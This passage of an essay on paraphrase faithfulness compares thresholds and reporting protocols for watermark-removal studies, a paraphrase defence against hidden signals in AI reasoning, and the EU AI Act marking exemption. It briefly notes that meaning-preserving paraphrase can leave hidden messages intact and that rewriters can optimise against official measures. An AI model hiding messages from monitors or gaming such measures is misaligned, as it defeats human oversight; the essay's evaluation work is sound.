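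A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose faithful rewrites score 0.90 on average and unfaithful ones 0.80, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two kinds are equally common. If accepting an unfaithful rewrite costs a and rejecting a faithful one costs r, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

τ = 0.85 + 0.025 · ln(a / r).

The best threshold is 0.91 if wrongly accepting a rewrite is ten times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, and 0.79 if the reverse is true. A compromise of 0.85 would accept 16% of rewrites that change the meaning and reject 16% of those that preserve it. Under either set of priorities, the expected harm would be about 2.4 times what it would be with the best threshold for those priorities.

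This objection weakens as measures become more accurate. If the standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the two best thresholds would be 0.86 and 0.84, and a compromise would do little harm. No current measure is nearly that accurate on freely worded rewrites.

The three uses also require different things to be preserved, and a more accurate measure would not remove that difference. An attacker may need to keep only the gist of a report. A monitor needs every claim and every expression of doubt, and the law requires style and intent to be preserved as well. Two people could agree completely about what a rewritten text says and how it says it, yet reach different verdicts because one is judging an attack and the other an exempt edit.

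The law also gives safety teams no reason to adopt its definition. The European Commission excludes reasoning and chains of thought from the marking duty because they are intermediate processing steps. A safety team that used the legal definition anyway would also be affected by changes in how the Commission applies it, such as the reversal on translation.

Any standard for rewriting would gradually become less informative, because rewriters can optimise against an official measure. A safety team could also meet the standard without removing a hidden message, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning keeps any signal that the meaning carries. The standard's wording would have to make clear that meeting it shows only that the meaning was preserved.

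Differences in content and in the consequences of errors are good reasons to reject a common threshold, but the three groups could still test their measures on the same texts and report results in the same form. The other two problems would exist even if each group had its own standard.

### One measure with one threshold

A single number would be easy to check and hard to dispute, and Puccetti comes close to proposing one. He rates a watermark as fully resilient if it remains detectable until 40–50% of the words have changed. He suggests the 50% limit may also help identify when the AI's role was only assistive and the text therefore needs no disclosure. He calls the limit arbitrary and says he chose it because it is often the largest change that researchers test.

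The edit ratio that Shan and colleagues use suggests how such a rule would work. B changes 10% of the words in the loan sentence, E 25% and C 30%. A and D both score 100%. A scores that high because moving a phrase counts as deleting it in one place and inserting it in another. A 50% limit would therefore treat the false figure as a light edit and the passive version and the translation as heavy ones.

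The rule also doesn't fit the exemption, because it counts a person's changes to AI text, while the exemption in Article 50(2) depends on how far the AI changed its input. If an AI system writes a 1,000-word essay and a student replaces 600 of the words, the rule makes the AI's role assistive. But the essay was AI-generated to begin with, and according to the guidelines, content that mixes AI and human material can still require a mark. Article 50(2) is concerned with the reverse case. If the student writes the essay and the AI system replaces 600 words, the same count means that the AI changed most of the text.

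Puccetti writes that counting words isn't enough to assess assistive use and that content and meaning should be considered, but he knows of no method that directly investigates this. He found that computer science conferences, such as those of the Association for Computational Linguistics, generally tolerate AI help with writing but want authors to disclose ideas that came from AI. The conferences leave doubtful cases to editors and have no numerical test.

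A single threshold would still not suit all three uses if an embedding score replaced the word count. Frias found that the best threshold depends on how closely the rewrites follow the original's wording, so it could differ between uses even if errors were equally serious in each. The same score would also indicate different degrees of similarity in different languages.

### One protocol with separate thresholds

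Researchers could instead agree on what to report and let the threshold vary by use. Watermark detection already works somewhat like this. Most studies report how many marked texts a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, although Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want to flag fewer than one human text in a million. Readers can compare detectors at the shared rate, while each provider remains free to choose how many false accusations to accept.

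The equivalent for meaning would be the share of faithful rewrites that a measure accepts when its threshold is set to accept only 1% of unfaithful ones. In the bell-curve model, that threshold is about 0.92, and the measure accepts only 37% of faithful rewrites. A safety team would learn far more from this figure than from an average similarity of 0.90.

A protocol for any of the three uses would record at least six things. The example is an invented test of paraphrased loan reasoning:

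| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Who relies on the text and what they already know | A loan officer who takes figures literally and has no other file |
| Purpose | The decision, and what must survive for it | Approve or refuse; employment, amount, period and any stated doubt |
| Measure | The procedure, with model version, prompt, language and text length | A named model answers 12 questions from each version |
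| Baseline | Scores for unrelated answers to the same prompt and for small edits that change the meaning | The same passages with "monthly" for "annual" or a missing "not" |
| Human agreement | The question put to raters, their number, and agreement corrected for chance | Five raters, with agreement reported separately for figures and tone |
| Error rates | Unfaithful rewrites accepted and faithful ones rejected, with sample sizes | 2% and 15%, from 500 pairs of each kind |

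Each use would add its own result, measured on the same texts. For a removal attack, that is the share of texts that lose the watermark and keep their meaning. For the paraphrase defence, it is how well a decoder can still read a planted signal after paraphrasing. For the exemption, it is how many edits that changed the meaning were left unmarked by the provider.

The party whose rewrite is being tested could still abuse the protocol by choosing a purpose that is easy to satisfy. A provider might say that its reader is a clerk who sorts files by employment, and B would then pass. The purpose should therefore come from the people who depend on the text or from a fixed list. For a general-purpose editing tool, that list would have to include demanding readers, such as a doctor or a court.

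Error rates also need to be reported with their sample sizes. If a measure wrongly accepts 20 of 200 unfaithful rewrites, its true error rate could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. If a provider reported only "10%", readers wouldn't know that the tool could be either tolerable or poor.

Reporting alone can't settle whether a company has to mark a particular edit. The law requires a yes-or-no answer, so somebody would still have to choose the exemption's threshold. Under the protocol, they would at least have to state how many faithful edits will get a mark and how many altered texts will go unmarked.

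### A shared set of judged pairs

Error rates are comparable only if people measure them on similar texts. A shared collection of original and rewritten texts, with human judgments of each pair, would provide such texts. Measure 3.5 of the Code already encourages signatories to help build public benchmarks and reference datasets for marking and detection, and these pairs would be a sensible addition to them.

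Raters should get narrower questions than whether two texts "mean the same": whether every claim survived, whether the rewrite added one, whether the tone changed, and whether a reader would infer a different intent. For E, most raters would presumably say that the claims survived and the tone changed. Each use could then have its own rule for combining the answers. A removal study might require only that the claims survive, while a regulator would also require the tone and intent to stay the same. This would handle the disagreement about what to preserve better than any choice of measure could.

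Raters will disagree about pairs like C, so the collection should include the number who gave each answer rather than a single verdict. If three out of five raters thought the claim survived, a measure that rejects the pair isn't clearly wrong.

A useful collection would be large. Ten kinds of edit in the EU's 24 official languages, with 100 pairs for each combination, would require 24,000 pairs, and five raters per pair would produce 120,000 sets of answers. A group of large AI companies could afford this, but it would cover only one length and style of text. The most relevant examples of reasoning are also hard to obtain, because developers publish little of what their models write while working.

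A public collection would lose value once developers trained their models or measures on it. The organisers could keep part of it secret and replace some of the pairs each year. They would also need new pairs written to fool the leading measures, since ordinary rewrites reveal little about which changes of meaning a rewriter could get past a measure by searching for its weaknesses.

Shared pairs of texts and a common protocol would work best together. The pairs show how often a measure is wrong, and the protocol requires people to state which errors matter for their purpose. The three uses would then share a standard for evidence, but they would still have different thresholds and sometimes different measures for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing.

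### What standards bodies are doing

Most work on standards for AI content concerns where the content came from and how to read its marks. When Bontcheva and colleagues completed the Code, digitally signed metadata was the only kind of mark with established standards for detection across companies. They call for watermarking standards and plan a task force in which signatories would share good practice and help develop benchmarks. The Code requires tests with paraphrased text, but its glossary defines neither "paraphrase" nor "meaning".

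The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been concentrating on other parts of the AI Act. In October 2025 they agreed to speed up their AI standards so they would be available by the last quarter of 2026, and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The European Commission says its request for this work concerns high-risk AI systems, which have separate duties.

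The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, convenes a collaboration on AI and multimedia authenticity under a partnership with the standards bodies ISO and IEC. ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* lists finding gaps in existing standards among the collaboration's aims. ITU's *Technical paper on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* sorts those standards into five groups: content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations, and watermarking. None of these groups is specifically about comparing the meaning of two texts, though a watermarking standard could include such a comparison to define which edits a watermark must survive.

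Other groups are working on related problems. MPAI (2026), a standards body for AI-based data coding, published a specification for assessing neural network watermarks on imperceptibility, robustness and the computation they require. W3C (2026), the web standards body, announced a community group on a common way to state how much AI was involved in writing a text. Its proposed scale runs from entirely human writing through AI assistance to fully automatic text without human oversight, and the group hopes to help authors and services comply with Article 50.

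A label of this kind depends on who wrote the text and who checked it, so an author could apply it without measuring similarity. But "AI-assisted" would apply whether the AI corrected a comma or reversed a claim. If the Code's task force wants its benchmarks to distinguish these edits, it will have to specify what a paraphrase must preserve. The European Commission expects providers to follow consolidated findings and accepted good practice, not research that is still experimental, so a new test of meaning would probably need a record of successful use before regulators could expect every provider to adopt it.
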